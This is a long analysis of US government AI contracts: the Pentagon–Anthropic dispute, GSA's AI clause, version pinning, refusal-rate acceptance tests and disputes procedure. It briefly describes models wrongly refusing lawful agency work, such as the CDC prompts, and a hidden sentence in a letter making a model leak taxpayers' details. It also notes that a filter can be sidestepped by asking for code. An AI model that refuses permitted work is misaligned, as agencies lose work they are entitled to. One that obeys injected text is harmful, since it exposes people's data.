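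That claim is plausible for surveillance, because OpenAI can look for forbidden requests while Anthropic couldn't see them directly. It is weaker for weapons. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which its cloud-only agreement doesn't allow. But a model in a data center could in principle choose a target and send instructions over a radio link. The link might be too slow or too easy to jam for many weapons, but a weapon's autonomy depends on which decisions people still make, wherever the model runs.

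In some respects, the Pentagon accepted more vendor control from OpenAI than it had faced from Anthropic. Anthropic could not block anything on the Pentagon's systems, while OpenAI says it can filter requests as they arrive. The contract's wording may have made this easier to accept, because "all lawful purposes" puts the government's authority first. But the published clauses don't mention the safety stack or specify what happens when a filter blocks a lawful request. The Pentagon could claim a right to every lawful use, and OpenAI could answer that "may use" permits use but does not guarantee that the system will carry out every request.

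In the invented case, a filter that recognized the search would block it before any lawyer gave an opinion, and the agency would have to argue for access while its work waited. But a filter trained to spot mass location searches could stop a rescue agency from using the same kind of data to find people stranded by a flood, when hours matter. It could miss the original search if the agency asked the model only to write a database program and then ran the program on its own computers, because a request for code that groups phone signals by night looks much like one a delivery company might make.

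Engineers with clearances may be able to assess a project better than a filter can. But a few people can't watch thousands of users, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling their own managers what they have seen. A contract that relies on these engineers should specify whom they may tell about a suspected breach.

### Safety conditions

Limits on purpose often involve disagreements about values, while safety conditions can usually be measured. OpenAI's agreement cites the requirement in Directive 3000.09 that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons pass "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. The published text doesn't set a passing score or give OpenAI a role in judging the results, so the Pentagon would presumably decide whether a system had passed.

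A more precise condition would include a number. Suppose that 2,000 of the benefits agency's 500,000 claimants have moved, and that the model finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. The agency would get 1,800 correct matches and 4,980 false ones, so nearly three quarters of the people flagged would not have moved. The contract could require a caseworker to check every match until at least 95% of the model's matches were correct in a test on past cases that both sides accepted.

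A condition like this gives the two sides less to argue about during a dispute, because the checks continue until the model passes. The vendor also doesn't have to judge whether looking for false claims is good policy. However, it needs access to the test results, and an agency may be reluctant to share records about real claimants.

An agency can buy the tools to oversee an AI system and still not use them. GSA's draft clause of March 2026 would have required contractors to provide a way for the government to supervise an AI system, including a record of its main steps and decisions. But it did not require any official to read the record or to stop the system when something looked wrong. A vendor that thinks human checks are necessary for safety therefore has to make them a condition of use.

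### The General Services Administration's clause

That March draft would also have given civilian agencies their own any-lawful-use clause. GSA published it on March 6, a week after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The clause would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), a law firm alert, noted that Anthropic had objected to this condition in its dispute with the Pentagon.

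Under the draft, an AI system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but the vendor would not have had to retrain its model to comply. This would have removed filters that existed only to enforce a usage policy and left refusals that came from training. The rule could have caused new disputes, because users can't easily tell whether a refusal comes from a filter or from training, and vendors train their models partly to follow their policies.

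GSA also gave its clause priority over the vendor's terms. Many contracts contain an order-of-precedence clause, which ranks the documents in the agreement. In standard commercial contracts, the government's schedule of what it is buying comes first and the software license comes lower down. GSA treated its AI clause as part of that schedule and added that it would override any conflicting policy or commercial agreement. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned contractors that the override covered their own terms of sale and service. If the benefits agency had bought its model under the draft, the vendor's written ban on location tracking would have had almost no force.

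But the draft let the agency and the contractor agree on different license terms when the agency placed an order. A vendor could have restored a limit if the agency was willing and the vendor had some bargaining power. A small contractor reselling another company's model would probably have had little chance of doing so.

Industry objected, and GSA postponed the clause. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported in late March that the agency had extended the comment period to April 3. GSA's revision of June 17 dropped the broad license. According to Crowell & Moring, the government could use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, with the commercially available features it needed for that work. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license in its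 comments and asked for clearer limits on the government's ownership of data and intellectual property (PSC, 2026).

Under the June wording, whether the license covers the location search depends on how the benefits agency described the work. If the agency ordered a model for answering claimants' questions, the search falls outside the license, and the agency has to negotiate a change. If it ordered "fraud detection", the license probably covers the search. A vendor that wants a say over new uses should therefore object to a vague scope of work before it signs.

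GSA issued the final clause in late September as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will reported that contracting officers could use it immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Will's account of the changes since June does not mention a return to the broad license. The final clause still overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. A vendor that wants to keep a restriction should therefore negotiate it into the order itself, because the clause may override a restriction that appears only in an online policy.

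The agency can also suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed a performance problem. The government can therefore stop using the model as soon as a dispute begins, but a vendor has to negotiate for the right to pause its service.

The data rules make it harder for a vendor to detect misuse. The March draft had an "eyes off" rule that let the vendor's staff read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The final clause adds a category called "government usage context", which, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. A log of an agency's searches for thousands of people's homes would seem to fit. Agencies have good reason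 to keep such records confidential, but a vendor that promises to watch for misuse needs written permission to use them for that purpose.

The clause also sets conditions on how models behave. Most of an earlier requirement to follow "unbiased AI principles" is gone. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that this relieved Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar who thought the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. Her objection resembles the Pentagon's complaint about vendors' usage policies, which is that one side has written a vague standard and will decide what it means.

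By early December 2026, agencies were using the clause as a deviation while GSA prepared for formal rulemaking. GSA had planned to add it to its main catalogue contracts on November 6. On November 27, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the rulemaking as a future step. The public will get another chance to comment, so vendors and agencies that sign now can't be sure the wording will last.

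### Private limits and elected governments

The main objection to vendor limits, which the Pentagon raised against Anthropic, is that they are undemocratic. Voters can punish the officials who approve a location search, but not the vendor's executives. The vendor's reply, that the agency may buy from someone else, is weaker when few vendors have security clearances or when the leading ones refuse the same things. OpenAI wrote that several other leading AI companies generally share its limits. If all of them refused a lawful use, they would in effect ban it without legislation.

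The main objection to having no vendor limits is Anthropic's point that the law has gaps. If an investigator can review the location histories of 40 phones a day, reviewing six million would take 600 investigators a year. Nobody would have tried that, so Congress had little reason to decide whether it should be legal. A model might finish in days. The agency's own lawyers also decide whether the search is legal, and they work for the officials who want it. When a program is secret, the people it affects may never be able to challenge it in court. Congress can change the law, but that may take years.

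Neither objection applies equally to every kind of clause. When a contract prohibits a specific use, an official with legal authority has agreed to the prohibition, and the government can usually end the contract and buy elsewhere if it changes its mind. The vendor is therefore not vetoing public policy on its own. The democratic objection is much stronger against a usage policy that the vendor can rewrite at any time, or a filter that it can adjust without telling anyone.

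The argument about gaps in the law is strongest for uses that are secret, affect many people outside the contract and are hard to undo. A short list of named prohibitions is the best way to handle those uses, and the law can govern most others. Vendor-run filters could enforce the same list if the agency had a fast way to challenge mistaken blocks. A vendor with full discretion over its filters could block far more than the government had agreed to prohibit.

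TechRadar reported that Brown also argued that people's safety shouldn't depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies". A contract can reduce that dependence for a while, but only a legislature can set a rule for every vendor and every agency. The parties could agree that the ban on searching purchased location data will expire if Congress expressly authorizes such searches, since the vendor could then no longer say that lawmakers hadn't considered the question.

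## Contract terms for model changes, refusals and loss of service

A vendor can change what an agency gets from a model without changing the contract's use terms. The most visible change is a new version, which may be better on average but make different mistakes or refuse requests that the old version handled. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call this version drift and warn that even a beneficial update can cause it.

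Vendors also retire old versions. According to Zava, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice on September 30, 2026, that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead.

A filter change is harder to notice because the model keeps its name. For example, a vendor that tightens its filter against drug-making instructions might start blocking a police laboratory's chemistry questions overnight. A revised usage policy changes what the customer may do, but not the software. Suspending an account cuts off the whole service at once. The effect of each change depends on where the model runs.

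| Change | Model on the vendor's servers | Fixed copy on government systems |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The vendor can switch to it | The agency decides when to install it |
| Retired version | Service ends on the vendor's date | The copy keeps running, perhaps without support |
| Altered filter | The vendor can change it at any time | Whoever runs the system controls it |
| Revised usage policy | Binding if the contract lets the vendor revise it | The same, but the vendor can't enforce it technically |
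| Suspended account | Access stops immediately | The copy keeps running, but new versions stop |

### What Anthropic could do to the Pentagon's copies

In his March 2026 memorandum, Emil Michael warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, most of it from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, contradicted this for copies already in service. According to that evidence, Anthropic can't access a model once it has been delivered, and the model is static, so it can't degrade or change on its own.

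The Pentagon and its cloud providers test a new model by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

Although a company's account of its own product deserves some caution, the government relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own arguments. It had also begun auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

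The evidence covers one vendor's models on one customer's systems. Even a fixed copy of a model can give different results if the databases and software around it change. The copy also keeps any flaws it had on delivery.

### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The District Court's account doesn't describe those prompts. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons, so a public health agency's questions about dangerous germs might well have looked suspicious, but this is a guess.

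The repair seems to have taken some time. During the contract talks that began in December 2025, Anthropic told the Pentagon that the issue was "now almost resolved". Nothing suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

The District Court treated the episode as an ordinary product problem. The D.C. Circuit treated Claude's refusals of government requests as support for the Pentagon's decision to exclude the model, though its opinion's opening summary does not name the CDC.

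Both readings fit the facts. Anthropic helped remove the refusals, so they are better evidence that a model can fail at lawful work for reasons its user did not choose than that Anthropic would sabotage a customer, for which they are poor evidence. An agency can reduce the risk of such failures by testing the model on the agency's own work before relying on it.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

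In September 2025, Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry because the unit had broken Microsoft's standard terms, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian and two partner publications had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a review, and its president, Brad Smith, announced the cutoff on September 25.

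Even a vendor that hosts a service may not know what a customer is doing with it until journalists find out. Microsoft said in May that a review had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. It later found support for parts of the Guardian's report in its own business records, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft said its privacy commitments had kept it from looking at the ministry's stored data.

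Microsoft could enforce its terms without going to court because it ran the services on its own computers, which Anthropic did not do at the Pentagon. It kept providing other services, including cybersecurity for Israel. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its data elsewhere within days of the August report, so the cutoff may have done little to interrupt its work.

An agency that has built a hosted model into its daily operations might not be able to stop using it quickly. Wei and Shu point out that the mere possibility of withdrawal gives a supplier bargaining power over such a customer. A contract can reduce that power by limiting a suspension to the disputed use and requiring a written reason and some notice. The vendor will reasonably want an exception for cases where waiting could cause serious harm.

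### Advance notice

Advance notice lets an agency learn about a model change before something stops working. Giving notice takes the vendor little effort, because it usually plans a new version months ahead. But from notice alone, the agency won't know whether the new version can do its work, and the contract may give it no right to refuse the change.

Notice can also arrive late when the agency buys from a firm other than the model's developer. The June 2026 draft of GSA's AI clause would have required contractors to give 30 days' notice of any planned material change, such as replacing a model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a prime contractor can't make the developer warn it, and often learns of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. The coalition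 wanted contractors to be responsible only for changes they knew about or could reasonably discover.

GSA partly accepts this in its final clause. Zava explains that when a third party retires a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it. A contractor that built its product on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have waited until October 7 to pass on Anthropic's notice of September 30. The agency would have had 54 days left. If it had spent 30 of them testing the successor, it would have had 24 days to fix any problems and move its work.

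Some changes are too urgent for a notice period. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in a filter, 30 days' notice would give them another month to do so. For emergency changes, GSA's June draft required immediate notice, followed by a description of the available remedies, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026).

### Version pinning and support periods

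Version pinning keeps a named model version in service until the agency accepts a new one, so the vendor can't switch to a model the agency hasn't tested. A well-drafted clause also covers the filters and the vendor's standing instructions to the model, since changing either can alter the answers as much as a new version would.

Pinning works badly when the pinned model has a security flaw. Suppose a tax agency uses a model to read letters from the public, and someone discovers that a sentence hidden in a letter can make the model reveal other taxpayers' details. The vendor has fixed the problem in its newest version, but the agency needs three months to test that version. If the contract allows no exceptions to the pin, the agency must either keep using the flawed model until then or stop using AI to read letters.

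The contract could let the vendor add a temporary filter or switch off the affected function in an emergency, as long as it tells the agency immediately and removes the restriction once the agency has accepted a safe version. The agency should also decide in advance how its staff will work without the model. The contract must say who can declare an emergency, because a vendor that could do so alone might use that power to avoid its commitment to keep the model version fixed.

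A pin also needs an end date. Supporting an old version takes computers and staff even if few customers still use it, so a vendor will probably charge more for an open-ended promise or refuse to make one. A support period sets the minimum time the vendor will keep a version running and repair it. An agency that needs six months to approve a model should ask for at least six months of support after the successor becomes available. The 61 days that Anthropic gave developers for Sonnet 4.5 would be much too short.

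An agency with a fixed copy can enforce the pin itself by not installing updates. The support period still matters because the agency may need the vendor's help when it finds a fault. But a support promise is worth little if the vendor goes out of business, or if the prime contractor made it without getting a matching promise from the model's developer.

### An acceptance test with numbers

A new version may replace the old one only if it passes an acceptance test. If the test has no numeric threshold, the agency can call any new version inadequate while the vendor calls it an improvement.

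Suppose a food safety agency uses a model to summarize laboratory reports. Its contract lets it keep the old version if the new one raises the refusal rate on legitimate prompts by more than one percentage point. The agency runs 2,000 prompts from its past work through both versions. The old version refuses 40 of them (2%) and the new one refuses 70 (3.5%), a rise of 1.5 points.

That looks like a failure, but another 2,000 prompts might have given a different result. To estimate the sampling error, the agency counts the prompts on which the versions differ. The new version alone refused b = 45 prompts, and the old version alone refused c = 15. With n prompts in total, the standard error of the rise is

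√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which comes to about 0.39 percentage points. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rise, so it runs from about 0.7 to 2.3 points. The true rise could be on either side of the one-point limit.

The decision now depends on which party has the burden of proof. If the vendor must show that the rise is within the limit, the new version fails, because the top of the range is above one point. If the agency must show that the rise exceeds the limit, it can't reject the new version, because the bottom of the range is below one point. If the contract requires only that the measured rise be within the limit, the new version fails. If the contract specifies only "no more than one percentage point", the parties will already have seen the results when they argue about which test applies.

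A larger test can settle the matter. The table shows the results that 8,000 prompts would produce if the refusal rates stayed the same, followed by possible results after the vendor repaired the model.

| Test | Old version refuses | New version refuses | Measured rise (points) | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 prompts | 40 | 70 | 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| 8,000 prompts | 160 | 280 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
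| 8,000 fresh prompts after a repair | 160 | 176 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 |

With 8,000 prompts, the first version of the successor fails under all three rules. The repaired version passes under all three, so the agency has to accept it. The last row assumes that the old version refused 60 prompts that the new one didn't, and the new one refused 76 that the old one didn't. The agency should use fresh prompts for the second test, because a vendor that has seen the first set could fix the refusals on those prompts and little else.

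An average can hide a complete failure at a rare task. If 40 of the 8,000 prompts concern botulism and the new version refuses all of them, the overall refusal rate rises by just half a percentage point. The agency should therefore test its most important tasks separately, with enough prompts to estimate the refusal rate for each one reliably. If a model refuses none of 300 botulism prompts, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true refusal rate is below 1%. If it refuses none of 40, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

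The test also takes work, because running 8,000 prompts through two versions produces 16,000 answers. Four people who each read 200 a day would need 20 working days to read them all, which is nearly all of a 30-day window. Software could pick out the likely refusals, but somebody would still have to decide whether a vague or partial answer counts as one. The parties should agree on what counts as a refusal before the test.

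The agency also needs control of its testing tools. Zava noted that OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation service on November 30, the same day Anthropic was retiring Sonnet 4.5. A team that relied on the service to compare models would have had to replace its test and its model at the same time.

### Rollback

Even a good test misses some problems. Rollback lets an agency return to the previous version if the new one fails in daily use. For instance, a model might pass every test at a benefits office in March and then misread a form the office introduces in April.

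A right to roll back is useless if the vendor shuts down the old version on the day of the switch. Letson and colleagues report that GSA's June draft required contractors to describe any "rollback actions available" after an emergency change, but that requirement doesn't oblige them to make one available. A stronger term would require the vendor to keep the old version ready for a fixed time after the switch, perhaps 60 days. An agency that has fixed copies of the model can store the old version itself if its license allows this.

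Rollback is least useful when the vendor replaced the old version to fix a security flaw, because rolling back would restore the flaw. The agency may also have changed its own software to suit the new model and would have to undo those changes. Staff should therefore practice a rollback before they need one.

### Deadlines for repairing refusals

The CDC's experience suggests that a deadline for fixing mistaken refusals would also be a useful contract term. The right deadline depends on the cause. A vendor can often correct a filter in days, while getting approval to move an agency from a commercial version to a government one may take a few weeks. A refusal that comes from training may last until the vendor builds another model.

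A contract could give the vendor two working days to identify the cause of a refusal and ten to correct it if the cause is a filter. If the cause is in the model's training, the contract could require the vendor to offer another model or let the agency stop paying for the affected work. The agency would still lose the function for a while, but it would know how long to plan for.

The deadline shouldn't apply to refusals that the vendor intended and the agency accepted when it signed. If a contract bans using a model to track people, blocking a request to do so isn't a fault. The parties can avoid most arguments by attaching examples of requests the model should answer and requests it may refuse.

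In March, GSA tried a broader approach by banning refusals based on a vendor's "discretionary policies", and it kept the ban in the June draft. *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, written by the same trade association under its earlier name, the Coalition for Government Procurement, points out that all modern models have built-in safeguards against harmful requests and asks whether vendors would have to train future models without them. A repair deadline avoids that question because it deals with particular requests that the agency needs answered and leaves the vendor to find a safe way to answer them.

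### What the standard clauses provide

GSA's final clause, in force since October 2026, already covers some of these terms. It requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to let the agency try a successor model alongside the current one before they replace it. The agency gets at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, the same periods GSA proposed in March. Because the clause requires only reasonable efforts, a contractor who tries and fails may not have broken the contract.

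The final clause also requires a contractor to give notice within seven days of identifying a material change that makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards. This rule is little changed from the March draft. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, and by then the agency may have been using the worse model for weeks.

GSA's clause gives agencies a strong right to test. They can run their own automated benchmarks on the system as their staff use it, and under the March draft they did not have to show the vendor their questions. Keeping the questions secret stops the vendor from preparing for the test, but also from checking whether a failing score was fair. The March draft set no passing score and gave the agency no right to keep the old model if the new one failed. Zava's account of the final clause doesn't mention such a right either, so an agency that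 wants it should negotiate it into its order.

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), is more general. It tells agencies to seek contract terms that require notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components and that let agencies monitor a system's performance. It leaves the notice period and the required test scores to each agency. That makes sense for a policy covering everything from chatbots to medical software, but a contracting officer has to add those details before using the terms in a contract.

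The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, are voluntary terms for public buyers, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The high-risk version follows the EU's AI Act in calling for tests against measures and thresholds set in advance. It also makes the supplier correct a system that no longer meets the agreed requirements.

The European clauses are weaker on ordinary updates. They focus on a "substantial modification", broadly a change that affects whether the system meets the requirements or that alters its intended purpose. The food safety agency's successor model, with its refusal rate of 3.5%, might not count as one. The clauses also leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer has to put the one-point limit there.

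Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology, published version 2.0 of its AI model clauses in 2025. The clauses require a seller to get the buyer's approval before using AI to deliver a service. If the buyer approves a particular model by name and version, this requirement can work as version pinning, because the seller would need new approval to replace the model. If the buyer approves "AI tools" in general, the seller can probably change models without asking.

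## The formal claims process in government contracts

A clause that bans a use or requires a specific model version helps only if someone can decide whether the other side has broken it. For most US federal contracts, the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 determines who decides and how long they have. It works best for ordinary contract disputes, such as a builder's demand to be paid for extra work.

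The detailed rules are in Part 33 of the FAR and in the Disputes clause (52.233-1), which agencies put in almost every FAR contract. The government has been rewriting both since 2025. *FAR Overhaul Series* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Holland & Knight, found the process fundamentally unchanged in substance, but many sections have new numbers. Pentagon contracting officers have used the new Part 33 since February 1, 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation*. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed a permanent version in June. The council may also renumber every contract clause to begin with 52.4, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

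### From a claim to a decision

Suppose a food safety agency rejects a new version of a model, but the vendor, which holds the contract itself, believes the version passed the agreed test. The vendor has to keep the old version running for four more months and wants to recover the $240,000 this costs. To start the formal process, it must send the contracting officer a written claim for a specific sum within six years of the time the claim arose; an email complaint to the program manager is not enough. Under the rewritten Part 33, published on the *FAR Overhaul* website, agencies should make reasonable efforts to settle before a claim is submitted.

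Because the claim is for more than $100,000, the vendor must also certify it. Someone authorized to bind the company signs a statement that the claim is made in good faith, that the evidence is accurate and complete as far as the company knows, and that the sum is what the company believes the government owes. Congress required certification to discourage inflated claims. ACUS's *Contract Disputes Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies administrative procedure, describes it as one of the law's more controversial features. A vendor can correct a faulty certificate later. But if it can't support part of its claim because of fraud or misrepresentation, it owes the government that amount plus the cost of reviewing that part of the claim.

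The contracting officer then has 60 days to decide the claim or tell the vendor when a decision will come. Any later date must be reasonable for the claim's size and complexity. For a claim of $100,000 or less, the officer must decide within 60 days if the vendor requests it in writing. If the officer misses the deadline, the claim counts as denied under the U.S. Code, and the vendor can appeal.

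The contracting officer works for one of the two parties and may be reluctant to rule against a position that the head of the agency has taken in public. The appeal partly makes up for this, because the judges decide the case afresh and the officer's findings of fact do not bind them. The vendor can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days of receiving the decision or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. If it does neither in time, the officer's decision is final. The vendor has 120 days to appeal a board's decision to the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for government contract cases. If the vendor wins, the government normally owes interest from the day the officer received the claim.

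An agency can use the process too. If a vendor withdraws a pinned model early, the contracting officer can issue a written decision that the vendor owes the agency money, and the vendor has to appeal or pay.

A vendor can file a claim that doesn't seek money, because the Disputes clause also covers the "adjustment or interpretation of contract terms". For example, it could ask whether a license for answering claimants' questions allows the agency to search location records. The vendor wouldn't need to certify such a claim, but the officer might only have to answer within a reasonable time, since the 60-day deadlines depend on the sum claimed. In *Alliant Techsystems v. United States* (1999), the Federal Circuit confirmed that judges can rule on whether a contractor must do disputed work, instead of making it finish the work and then sue for money. Judges can decline to rule if money would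 be an adequate remedy.

An interpretation claim is the most useful part of the process for a dispute over permitted use, because it can produce a ruling on what the agency agreed to. But boards and the Court of Federal Claims generally can't order an agency to stop what it is doing under a contract, so a vendor that wins has to rely on the agency to follow the ruling.

### The duty to keep performing

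The contractor must normally keep working while a claim is pending. The Disputes clause, in the version adopted by the Department of Energy (2025), requires it to "proceed diligently with performance" and comply with the contracting officer's decision until the claim and any appeal are resolved. Mondaq's *Contract spotlight the duty to perform during disputes* explains that the same duty applies under the FAR's terms for commercial products. The government has no matching duty, since it can usually suspend or end the work.

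This interim rule exists because the government can't leave a warship half built during a dispute over the price of steel. It also protects an agency from losing a model during a dispute. If a vendor says its support period ended in June and the contracting officer decides that it lasts until December, the vendor has to keep the model running while it appeals.

The basic clause covers only disputes "arising under" the contract, meaning those that another clause in the contract could resolve, such as one that raises the price when the agency changes the work. A vendor that accuses the agency of breaking a usage ban could argue that no such clause exists, so it may stop work. Another version of the clause, Alternate I, removes this argument by also covering disputes "relating to" the contract. The Pentagon must use Alternate I for aircraft, missile systems and some other equipment, and whenever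 the contracting officer finds that continued performance is vital to national security or public health. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) reported that the June proposal would extend this wider duty to keep working to contractors generally.

The duty to keep performing during a dispute is hardest on a vendor that objects on safety grounds. In the earlier example, a veterans' hospital stops having nurses check a model's advice about which patients to see first. The contracting officer decides that the license recommends these checks but doesn't require them, while the vendor, which hosts the model, thinks patients could die without them. The vendor can appeal, but it has to keep the service running without the checks until the appeal is decided, which could take a year or more.

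If the vendor switches off the service, it risks being in breach itself. According to Cohen Seglias' *Duty to Diligently Proceed with Performance*, a contractor that refuses to follow the contracting officer's interpretation during a dispute has generally abandoned or repudiated the contract. The hospital could then end the contract, charge the vendor for the extra cost of a replacement, and record the failure where other agencies will see it.

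The vendor has a better argument before the officer rules. It only has to perform what it promised, so if the license excludes a use, a vendor that blocks only that use can say it is still performing. If the hospital has a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, the vendor rarely faces the choice, because the hospital doesn't need its help until it wants an update or repair.

Judges sometimes excuse a contractor that stops work. In *Malone v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit sided with a painting contractor who had quit a military housing job, because the contracting officer had let him do most of it to a standard the government later rejected. But a vendor that stops work risks a judge later finding that the agency's breach was not serious enough to justify stopping.

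The rule works well when a later payment can remedy the harm. A shipbuilder that wins its appeal recovers the price of its steel with interest, but paying an AI vendor does not help a patient whom the model wrongly placed at the back of the queue.

The Act lets agencies put a duty to keep performing in their contracts but does not itself impose one. The FAR prescribes the clause, however, so a vendor will seldom persuade a contracting officer to leave it out. The vendor can get similar protection by making the safeguard part of the work. For example, the hospital's contract could require a nurse to check every recommendation until any dispute about the checks is over. The duty to keep performing would then keep the checks in place.

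### Mediation and other agreed procedures

The parties can agree to use a less formal process at almost any stage, including before anyone files a claim. Part 33 mentions mediation, fact-finding, ombudsmen and arbitration, and encourages agencies to use such methods as much as possible. Both sides must consent, and their representatives must have authority to settle. If the officer or the contractor turns down the other's request to use one of these methods, they must explain why in writing.

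In a dispute over permitted use, the officer will often have a good reason to refuse. The statute that Part 33 cites tells agencies to consider avoiding these procedures when a matter raises significant questions of government policy, seriously affects people who aren't parties, or needs an authoritative ruling as a precedent. All three reasons could apply to a dispute over searching the location records of six million phones. They are much less likely to apply to a dispute over how many laboratory questions a new model refused. A mediator who understood the test might help settle that in a few days.

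Agencies can't require bidders to accept arbitration unless another law requires it. They can agree to binding arbitration only as their own guidelines allow, and the agreement must cap the award. The agreement can also limit the possible outcomes, so the parties could ask an arbitrator to decide only whether a new version passed its acceptance test.

Mediation does not extend the deadline for appealing a contracting officer's final decision. A vendor that negotiates for more than 90 days after the decision without appealing can no longer go to a board, although it can still sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The vendor should therefore file its appeal and keep negotiating. The boards also offer their own judges as mediators.

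### AI disputes that fall outside the Act

The Act defines a contractor as a party to a contract with the federal government. Cohen Seglias' *Government Contracting Database* explains that only a company in "privity of contract" with the government, meaning a direct contractual relationship, can submit a claim. A vendor that supplies its model through a prime contractor therefore usually can't submit a claim in its own name.

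An AI vendor working as a subcontractor can ask the prime contractor to bring the claim on its behalf. The prime contractor has to certify the claim, and under the rule from *Severin v. United States* (1943), it can recover the vendor's loss only if it is liable to the vendor for that loss. If the subcontract frees the prime contractor from all responsibility for what the government does, the claim can fail. The prime contractor also may not want to help, because a firm that earns $50 million a year from an agency has little reason to fight that agency over a supplier's usage policy.

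A license between the vendor and the agency might give the vendor another route to a claim. Avue Technologies, which sold software to the Food and Drug Administration through a reseller, accused the agency of violating the software license. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals dismissed the case because it did not consider Avue a party to a procurement contract. In 2024 the Federal Circuit sent the case back, holding that Avue only needed a non-frivolous allegation of such a contract for the board to hear it. The court did not decide whether the license was such a contract. A vendor that sells through others would be safer with its own short agreement on permitted uses, signed by the contracting officer.

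"Other transaction" agreements may also be outside the Act, which applies mainly to procurement contracts. An agreement to develop a prototype is generally not a procurement contract, even if the agency hopes to buy the finished product. The parties can write their own disputes terms into the agreement. If they don't, the company might still be able to sue for breach in the Court of Federal Claims, but it can't count on the Act's deadlines or its boards. Anthropic announced its July 2025 deal with the Pentagon as a prototype other transaction agreement, so the Act may not have covered even that direct contract.

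The Act also doesn't cover disputes about what a future contract should contain. A claimant must seek something "as a matter of right" under an existing contract. When the Pentagon wanted an any-lawful-use clause for GenAI.mil, it had no right to require Anthropic's agreement, and Anthropic had no right to the new work on its own terms. An existing contract gives a vendor some protection, because the FAR's standard commercial terms allow changes only when both parties agree in writing. But if the vendor refuses a change, the agency can usually end the contract.

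A vendor that dislikes a clause in a planned purchase can sometimes file a protest, a formal objection to the terms or result of a competition. It normally has to protest the terms before bids are due. The agency then generally can't award the contract while the protest is pending, unless it finds an urgent reason to go ahead. This interim rule is more favorable to the vendor than the one for claims. The vendor would probably still lose, because agencies have wide discretion over what they need. A protest also doesn't help when the agency is negotiating with one company and has not announced a competition.

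The formal process played a part in the Anthropic dispute through claims over costs. Mayer Brown (2026) reported that the designation led to claims for equitable adjustment, which is a change to a contract's price or schedule to compensate for a government action. For example, a contractor that spent $400,000 replacing Claude in a logistics program could seek that sum from the Pentagon. The case would probably not address whether Anthropic's two bans were reasonable.

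The same problem remains even when the vendor has a direct contract and a strong case. A company that refuses to support mass surveillance wants the surveillance to stop, and compensation years later would do little for the company or the people being watched.

### The Act's timetable and the Pentagon's deadline

The table compares the three days that Hegseth gave Anthropic on February 24, 2026, with the time the Act would have allowed if the company could have submitted a certified claim for more than $100,000 that day. It assumes that the contracting officer took the full 60 days to decide and that the company received the decision on the 60th day.

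| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic | 3 days | February 27, 2026 |
| Contracting officer decides, or names a later date | 60 days | April 25, 2026 |
| Company appeals to a board | 90 days from the decision | July 24, 2026 |
| Company sues in the Court of Federal Claims instead | 12 months from the decision | April 25, 2027 |

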